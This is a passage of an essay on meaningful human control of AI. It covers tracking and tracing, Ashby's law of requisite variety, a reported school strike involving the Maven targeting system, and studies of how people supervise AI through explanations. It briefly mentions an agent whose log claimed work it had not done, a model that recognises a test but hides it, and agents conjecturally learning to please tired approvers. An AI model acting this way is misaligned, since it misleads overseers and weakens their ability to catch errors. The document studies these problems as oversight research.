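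Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the relevant facts. One of their examples is a military system that reports whether children are present at a target. It must report children if there are any and not if there are none, and it must be disposed to get this right in other circumstances too. Its next action must also change with the reasons of the people behind it.

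One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It could give correct answers this way, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A tester could discover this without reading the network's weights, by showing it huskies in the snow. But the tester would have to think of snow first, and looking inside the network might suggest it.

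Tracking does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty because of that control.

### What tracing asks people to understand

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash and still be responsible, because he was sober when he chose to drink before driving. The tracing condition extends this idea to systems that involve many people and machines. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

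This condition is in some respects much weaker than premise 3. It concerns behavioural understanding, meaning what a system can do and what effects it may have, and does not mention internal steps. One person is enough, so the users and the public may all remain ignorant. Someone who could have found out but did not bother also counts as "in a position to understand", and therefore cannot plead ignorance.

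In another respect the condition is demanding, because the same person must have both the knowledge and the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. The organisation as a whole has the necessary knowledge, but the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

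Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone. The list includes the drone's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. The general could answer most of these questions with trial results and a good knowledge of the staff. Only the question about tampering clearly concerns the software's inner workings, and an engineer could answer it. Even so, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently assess all of this properly.

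One of the duties Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe comes close to requiring in-principle intelligibility. Modern aircraft have systems that swerve to avoid a collision, and the pilot can override them. Before relying on such a system, a pilot must check, or have others check, that it will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. A company that sells a system nobody can examine breaks this duty, unless tests can replace examination.

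Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, thinks the theory is deliberately vague about whether tracing requires knowledge of a system's typical behaviour or of its inner logic. He quotes Santoni de Sio as writing in 2024 that explainability is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for dealing with responsibility gaps. Kozlovski thinks explanations will often be needed when a system advises a person who then decides. In an example he takes from Baum and colleagues, a manager named Herbert rejects April's job application on the recommendation of an accredited system. Herbert has good grounds to trust the system, but it is biased against Black women. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination and cannot answer for it either, since he is only passing on the system's verdict.

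That seems right about Herbert. But a bias of this kind shows in the system's behaviour, and whoever accredited the system could have detected it by comparing decisions on applications that differed only in the applicant's race and sex. Tracing therefore leads to the accreditors. The comparison would still not give Herbert anything to tell April about her own application, but what an employer owes her is a separate question from whether anyone controls the system.

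### Four properties of a hiring system

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can aim for. One of its two examples is also about hiring. An employer hoping to save money and hire a more diverse staff has candidates answer set questions on video. An AI system scores them on traits such as creativity and conscientiousness, using their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who go on to the next round. Neither the candidates nor the employer get an explanation of the scores.

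The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which automated driving may operate. Those are limits on what a system can do, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add limits on what it ought to do. The employer's reasons here include reducing discrimination, while candidates care about having a say in how they present themselves. A domain that respects both might let the software score what candidates say but not their faces.

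The people and the software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. An employer and a candidate may already disagree about what creativity is. The network measures it by whatever went along with good reviews in the past, so if managers used to favour people who smiled a lot, it may count smiling as a sign of creativity.

The third property is a balance between ability, authority and responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who is formally free to hire anyone, but in practice just signs the software's list, has authority without the ability to use it well.

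Finally, what the system does must be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. The manager who sets the pass mark must know that they are responsible for the rejections that follow. An investigator who starts from a rejected candidate must also be able to find out who set the mark and who chose the performance reviews as training data. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition. They regard all four properties as necessary for meaningful control, but not as a guarantee of it.

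The hiring system does badly on every count, but the employer could repair most of the damage without looking inside the network. It could leave out the candidates' faces, record who set the pass mark and have a manager watch some of the rejected videos. It is harder to check whether the network's creativity scores measure creativity. The employer can compare the scores of the people it hires with their later work, but to learn how rejected candidates would have done, it would have to hire a few at random from below the pass mark. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues instead suggest explanations that connect a score with what the candidate did in the interview and with what competence means in that job. If such explanations were reliable, they would be much cheaper than hiring people at random.

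### Which reasons count, and what happens when they run out

Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, which can be motivating or normative. A motivating reason is one that somebody acts on, while a normative reason really counts in favour of an action. If a manager rejects an applicant because of her foreign accent, the accent is his motivating reason, but it is usually not a good one. According to Kozlovski, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that tracking must concern normative reasons. Guidance control is about the ability to act for good reasons. An addict who follows every craving responds perfectly to his motives, yet he is the standard example of someone who lacks control.

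Veluwenkamp also points out a drawback of this. According to some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everybody. If so, a system that tracks good reasons does not track any particular person's reasons. Tracking then cannot help to identify who is responsible, which leaves only the tracing condition to do so.

Kozlovski doubts that a system should always follow good reasons. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. It is not obvious that the car should refuse, even though the decision is terrible. A moral operational design domain could settle the matter by specifying that the car does not evaluate destinations. If Veluwenkamp is right, though, anyone who wants to verify tracking needs some justificatory understanding, because checking that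 the system did what its owner wanted is not enough.

Kozlovski's own objection is that good reasons often do not settle what to do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they are not exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would hardly settle the choice. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is very common. If a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A rather than patient B, and cites A's age as the reason, the doctor learns something that favours A, but not why it should outweigh everything that favours B. Designers could give every reason a numerical weight and add them up, but in many cases the weights would be made up. Kozlovski finds it absurd to calculate the ideal response to a mutiny in this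 way.

Even understanding the mechanism perfectly would not solve this problem. If engineers found that the network had broken the tie by postcode, they would probably want to stop it, but they would still have to decide who or what should choose when the reasons favour neither option. A hospital could send such cases to a panel or draw lots, provided the system can recognise them. People would then control the choice even if they could not explain how the system sorts the other cases. Kozlovski mentions the proposal that systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but warns that this could make the systems much less useful.

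### Eight disturbances and two responses

Cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, treats control as the ability to keep an outcome where it should be. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, set out a limit on this ability that he called the law of requisite variety. A disturbance occurs, a regulator chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Assume that two different disturbances always have different outcomes if the regulator responds to both in the same way. Then

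distinct outcomes ≥ distinct disturbances / distinct responses

Take eight disturbances and two responses, A and B, with outcomes labelled by letters.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome after A | p | q | r | s | t | u | v | w |
| Outcome after B | q | p | s | r | u | t | w | v |
| Regulator's choice | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
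| Result | p | p | r | r | t | t | v | v |

The regulator has reduced eight possible outcomes to four, the fewest possible with two responses. It must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, and by assumption, different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, it would need eight responses.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a logarithmic version:

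V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances before the regulator acts, as the walls of a well-insulated house absorb changes in the weather. Without buffering, the example gives a minimum of 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 bits, which again means four outcomes. One bit of buffering would lower the minimum to two outcomes.

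Understanding an AI system is not sufficient for controlling it. A supervisor who can only approve or reject what the system proposes has two responses. If the proposals can go wrong in eight ways that each need a different correction, she cannot keep the result on target, even if she understands the system perfectly.

The limit doesn't apply to an off switch, because an off switch breaks the assumption behind it. The switch turns the system off whatever has gone wrong, so it can work without anyone understanding the fault. But it only helps where being off is safe, as it is for a chatbot but not for a system that is landing a plane.

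Having more responses does not help a supervisor who does not know which one to choose. Another Principia Cybernetica Web entry, *Law of Requisite Variety*, gives a second reading of the law, in which the available information limits how well a regulator can select its responses. Suppose the supervisor has eight responses but sees only a red or a green light. She can match at most two responses to what she sees, so there are again at least four possible outcomes.

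She lacks information about which disturbance has occurred, but she does not need to know what caused it. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby was interested in systems so large that people must regulate them without ever knowing them completely.

### What a good regulator has to know

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper whose title sounds like a proof of premise 3: *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a system in some state s, a regulator that gives a response r, and an outcome z that depends on both. They called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

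H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. This is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always give the same response to the same state of the system, so the response r is a function h(s) of the state s. If a regulator sometimes gave two responses to one state and they led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response that leads to the more probable one. If both responses led to the same outcome, one of them would be unnecessary. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a function a model of the system.

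This is a very thin kind of model. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 follows such a function but contains nothing about boilers or radiators. If one response is best in every state, the "model" can ignore the state. The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the state directly, so it does not cover a supervisor who has to infer the state from a few signs. It counts a regulator as good if it makes outcomes predictable, even if the predictable outcome is a disaster.

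Neither result requires a regulator to have mechanistic understanding. The regulator needs information about the system's state and a rule for how to respond to each state. A person who knows such a rule has behavioural understanding.

But the proofs do not show how to find the rule. Trial and error, which was enough for riders, works only if situations repeat and people can survive their mistakes. Someone who understands an engine can predict what will happen if it runs out of oil without trying it. When a situation has not been tested, or is too dangerous to test, knowledge of the mechanism may be the only source of a good rule. Sometimes the state itself is also hidden inside the system, as when a model has recognised a test but answers as if it had not. A reliable indicator of this would be very useful for control, even if nobody could explain how the rest of the network produces its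 answers.

So premise 3 is false as a general claim about control. A weaker version is plausible for the most capable AI systems. Where tests don't reliably predict later behaviour and failures are too harmful for people to rely on learning from them, people may have to examine a system's internal workings to find out what it will do.

### Understanding that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised a different problem in his 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*: people may understand a machine too late for their criticism to matter. He allowed that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but said the machine might finish its task long before they do. For example, if an AI system takes 20 actions per second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read the explanation of one, the system will have taken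 another 600 actions before she can object.

Being able to understand a system in principle would not give a person control over it if it acts too fast for them to interfere. People have to exercise control before it runs. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Speed therefore makes it more important to predict what the system will do, because nobody can correct a bad prediction while it is running.

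One way to act beforehand is what Amoroso and Tamburrini, in Calvert's summary, call boxed autonomy, in which a person confines the weapon to an operational box, such as a certain area and period. The alternatives are for a person to monitor the weapon at all times or to handle every critical event, and neither works if the weapon is much faster than the person. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) similarly argues that unpredictable weapons can be morally acceptable under restricted conditions, though it also calls for a ban on weapons that no human supervises. A box limits how much harm a weapon can do, but it doesn't protect a school inside the box.

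Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more optimistic about people who do not understand their machines. They think practical judgment, trained by experience and good character, can make up for much of what operators cannot see in an opaque system. An operator can learn to read the signs that a system is reaching its limits, as a handler does with an animal. But they also think that no one should deploy a system without a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious these would be.

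Their default is not to use opaque systems. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up, and they allow a commander to use an opaque system when she would otherwise run out of judgment. In their example, a commander can handle the threats she faces now but not a second front, and neither her colleagues nor any transparent system can relieve her. She might then let an opaque system shoot down incoming missiles and keep the other decisions for herself.

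This is sensible, if incomplete, and it fits Wiener's warning better than it may seem to. The commander uses her judgment to decide whether to switch the system on and what limits to set. Interceptions happen far too fast for her to judge each one.

But it is doubtful that she can acquire the judgment she needs. A missile defence crew may rarely see its software fail, and Wood and Rebera note that developers may replace a system before anyone has fully reviewed it. Experiments can also test whether supervisors notice an AI system's mistakes. Another weakness is the rule that people who have delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgment left, because otherwise they delegated too much. A commander who followed this rule would have little judgment left to deal with a surprise.

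### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the deaths at the school on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

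Palantir disputes part of this, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but nobody has publicly established whether Claude played any part in this strike. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role Claude had, if any (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

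Kozlovski lists Maven among the systems that recommend targets to people, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. But a person's approval alone does not satisfy the tracing condition, which also requires someone to be in a position to understand how old the information behind a recommendation might be and what could happen if it was wrong, and to know that they would answer for the result.

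If the reports of ignored warnings are correct, somebody probably was in that position. Tracing would then lead to whoever ignored the warnings, and the cause would be negligence rather than opacity. Alternatively, the officers may have assumed that the software had checked the dates, while its makers assumed that the officers would. Nobody would then have met the condition, as with the programmers and commanders Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagined. A third possibility is that an AI model turned old records into a confident recommendation in a way nobody can reconstruct. Better mechanistic understanding would clearly have helped only in this third case, and the public evidence does not show which of the three is true. If the attackers did not know that the building was a school, tracking failed regardless, because the decision to strike did not respond to the presence of children.

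A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. At that pace, spending an hour checking each target would keep more than 40 people busy around the clock. The average does not show how long anyone had to consider each target, since several teams can work at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets in advance.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the text covers only weapons that select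 and attack targets without further human intervention, it will not apply to a system like Maven, which leaves the final decision to a person.

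## What experiments show about people who supervise AI with explanations

Many laws and company policies also leave the final decision to a person, and some say the person should get an explanation of what the system recommends. This applies premise 3, that someone who can see why an AI system reached an output should be better at catching bad ones. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, and explanations have usually helped much less than one would expect.

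### How to measure supervision

In experiments where an AI system recommends and a person decides, researchers compare the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the two as a team. They also look at overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output that the person could have caught, and underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one.

An invented example shows how an explanation can raise trust without raising accuracy. A clerk sorts 100 insurance claims into valid and invalid. She would get 75 right alone, and the AI alone gets 80 right. When she sees only the AI's recommendations, she accepts 68 of the 80 correct ones and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones.

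68 + 10 = 78

The software then starts adding a short explanation to each recommendation. The explanations sound sensible, so she accepts 72 of the correct recommendations but overrules only 6 of the wrong ones.

72 + 6 = 78

She now follows the AI in 86 cases instead of 78, and she may well report that she understands it better. But the team is no more accurate than before. It is still more accurate than the clerk alone and less accurate than the AI alone.

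When a case has only two possible answers, team accuracy is

a × c + (1 − a) × r

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its right recommendations that the person accepts, and r the share of its wrong ones that she overrules. The explanations moved c from 0.85 to 0.90 and r from 0.50 to 0.30. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same shift would raise team accuracy from 83% to 87%, even though the clerk would catch fewer of its errors than before. So team accuracy is a poor measure of control. If a supervisor is there to stop rare disasters, what matters most is r.

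### Apartments, beer reviews and 106 experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The shorter of two formulas used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot.

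People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they had gained some behavioural understanding. The experiments tested supervision with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, and its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. Going by the published test statistics, the difference was roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which repeated the first with prices closer to the American average.

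In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they learned anything about the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, they did not estimate first and the harm returned, but it almost disappeared when a message in red pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula had probably done harm by drawing people's attention away from the apartment.

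Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help. In the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than the human-AI team, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

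On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, better than either alone. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI gave 88%, which was not significantly different. These averages don't show that, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people found most of the AI's mistakes there easy to spot.

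*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported them as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether people received an explanation made no significant difference.

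Who was better at the task to begin with mattered far more. The team beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, human supervision will get worse as AI systems become better at the task than their supervisors, which is when people who worry about control want supervision most.

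### Language models and agents

Most of those experiments used older systems that picked from a few options. A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer it gives, which might make its explanations more useful or merely more persuasive.

The overall pattern has held so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had found 420 suitable papers. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of person and AI by 0.35, though the second figure comes from only 54 experiments. This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence that explanations improve supervision, because the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Explanations could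 also produce larger gains simply by making people accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were.

Experiments that separate right answers from wrong ones are more informative. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with a language model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Some also saw the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. The third column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

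| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their numbers support this only weakly, since written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers far more than of wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, every figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points mean little. The table does show that every group was poor at catching wrong answers, since even the best group accepted nearly half of them.

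Explanations clearly helped in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered LSAT questions with an AI's help. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With explanations, they accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% instead of 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% instead of 27.5%), though they still missed more than half of its errors. By the formula above, these figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who saw explanations did better than the AI, and people who didn't did worse.

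Supervising an agent is harder than judging a single answer, because an agent carries out many steps on its own, such as browsing websites or editing files. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. One participant asked for a Hawaiian pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

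The researchers then designed a better display, which listed what the task required, what the agent had assumed and where the evidence for each point was. Participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right if they had used the new display (g = 0.85). Only 12 people took part, so these figures are rough, but the increase in misplaced confidence is worrying for anyone who wants to base control on explanations.

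*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how 36 people supervised a coding agent while writing Python programs with it. The study added no explanations, but participants could ask the agent anything. In a third of the tasks, the agent's program contained a hidden defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

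### Why people miss errors

One proposed cause is overload. The best evidence for it comes from the apartment experiments, where a short warning about the odd combination of rooms almost eliminated the harm. Agents make the problem much worse because their logs can run to many pages. Participants who checked the browsing agent complained that its log was long and repetitive, but a short summary could hide the step that had gone wrong.

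People also take an explanation as a sign of competence. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. Participants were worst at spotting errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. They judged only 39% of the wrong results correctly, compared with 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements, though part of the gap may be because the tasks differed between displays. Still, a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out correctly, since an agent can look up opening hours on the right website and read the wrong line.

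The effect of lack of time is harder to assess. In the Python study, people who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that people find more defects when they check more slowly. In interviews before the experiment, regular users of AI told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been right many times before.

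Warnings also wear off. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a supervisor's suspicion can fade within minutes.

Many supervisors also lack the authority to overrule a system, or face consequences for doing so. A caseworker with a daily quota may be free to reject any recommendation as long as she doesn't do it often. These constraints could matter a great deal in offices and hospitals, but they cannot explain the laboratory results, because participants could overrule the AI whenever they liked and many earned more if they did so correctly.

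### When explanations help

A busy supervisor has reason to check an output only if checking takes less time than she expects to lose by not checking. If she thinks that 5% of an agent's results are wrong and that a wrong one takes an hour to fix, a check is worth at most 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes of her time, so she will skip one that takes ten minutes. An explanation that points her to the evidence for each claim might cut the check to two minutes, and then she should do it. But an explanation that merely sounds competent doesn't shorten the check, and it may lower her estimate of the error rate to 1%, which would make checking worth at most 36 seconds to her.

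So explanations should help most when they make an answer easy to verify. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Readers can check an argument about a logic question in a somewhat similar way, by comparing each step with the text. This may be why explanations worked on the LSAT questions in 2026, but it doesn't explain why they failed on LSAT questions for Bansal's group, who used short arguments written by a person and also showed everyone the AI's confidence. Highlighted words in a beer review save hardly any work, since the reader has to read the review anyway. A school-leaver who can't solve a physics problem often can't check a solution either.

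The evidence also has to be independent of the system. The browsing agent's display showed a green tick for a requirement if it was recorded as met in the agent's own log, so an error in the log would make the tick wrong too.

Other conditions have more to do with the supervisor. People did better when they committed to their own estimate before they saw the model's output, and when their attention was drawn to what was unusual about a case. Knowing the task well helped both the programmers and the bird-watchers. Seeing arguments against an answer may also help, though when Bansal's group highlighted the evidence on both sides, the human-AI team did no better than with confidence scores alone. Palod and colleagues mention a study by Kim and others in which sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on all answers.

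### Rules that assume supervision works

Governments mostly wrote their rules as if people could supervise algorithms reliably. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. According to Green, the last group generally calls for overseers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

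He argues that these rules fail in two ways. First, people cannot do what the rules ask of them, even when they have the authority to overrule the algorithm. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black.

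The second failure is that the rules make bad systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change the sentence, and that it needs to be accurate if it does, however much discretion the judge has.

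Such rules can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under the tracing condition, responsibility should trace to him at least as much as to the detective, because he knew the system's limits and used it anyway.

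Green is convincing about blame, but he goes too far when he concludes that a government should improve or, failing that, stop using any algorithm it would not trust without frequent human overrides. The AI that identified birds was worse than the people it advised, and nobody would have let it decide alone, yet it raised their accuracy from 81% to 90%. Green also mentions that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. A government needs to know whether its own officials catch its system's errors, and it can find that out before it relies on those officials.

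### Approving an agent's actions all day

Laboratory experiments are short. Bansal's participants took about 15 minutes on average. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is about people who supervise agents for months, and it argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent typically stops and asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. After enough of these requests, users stop reading them, which the industry calls approval fatigue. Users must also follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that appear faster than anyone can read. And because the agent does the work, users don't get the practice that would have kept up their own skills.

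The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in 1983, writing about operators of automated plants. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that those operators did not face. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired users will reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. The agents would gradually learn to produce whatever tired users approve, even though no one intended it.

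This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence that people miss errors is strong, but its evidence that supervising AI wears down their skills is more preliminary and comes partly from programmers' accounts of their own experience. The feedback loop is a plausible conjecture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, describe approval fatigue as a core weakness. It also cites Anthropic's usage data, which show that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention, though the data don't show how much trouble they miss.

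Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known mistakes in an agent's output and counting how many the supervisor catches. If she catches 8 of 20, her catch rate, r, is about 0.4. This rate can't be calculated from ordinary records because nobody knows how many real errors got through. They also suggest that users record their own view before they see the agent's, that agents present related actions together for review, and that the person who approves an action should not profit from it. They acknowledge that an employer who measures people this closely could misuse the results.

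They also argue that better explanations are necessary but not enough to solve the problem, because an explanation only works if the reader still has the attention and skill to question it. Even a perfect explanation would not change a quota under which people are penalized for reading carefully.

### What these failures leave open

Many of the explanations in these experiments gave no understanding of the AI, so the results don't show that understanding is useless for control. For the LSAT questions in Bansal's study, one of the researchers condensed the explanation of the right answer from a preparation book and made up a plausible argument for each wrong answer. In the physics problems, the arguments for and against an answer came from a different model than the one that had answered. Texts like these can't reveal a fault in the system, because they have no connection to what it computed.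 The experiments therefore mainly tested how people respond to persuasive text. Whether a model's own account of its reasoning is any better at revealing faults is a separate question.

This reply does not work for the apartment experiment. The formula was a complete and correct account of how the model reached its predictions, and it was short enough to remember, yet it made people worse at spotting the error. The participants were not property experts, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. But most people who supervise AI systems will not have an explanation as simple as a formula with two terms.

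Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, however, did use the formula to find the error. They could see how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, so they knew it would get the price wrong for an apartment with too many of them. They designed the test around this weakness and point out that doing so would have been harder with a black box. The warning that helped the participants therefore came from people who had studied the model in advance. Their understanding was useful because they had time to think about where the model would fail before anyone relied on it, while the participants had to judge one apartment after another with the price already in front of them.

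## How far an AI system's decision process can now be seen

Few AI systems are as easy to study in advance as the apartment formula. People can look for another system's weak points in three ways: by reading the system itself if it is simple enough, by reading the reasoning a language model may write out before it answers, or by having specialists examine the numbers inside a network.

### Models simple enough to read

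In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that need no separate explanation. Such a model, like the bank's points score, takes in ordinary facts about a case, such as a person's age or debts, and produces a result by a rule that a person can follow from start to finish.

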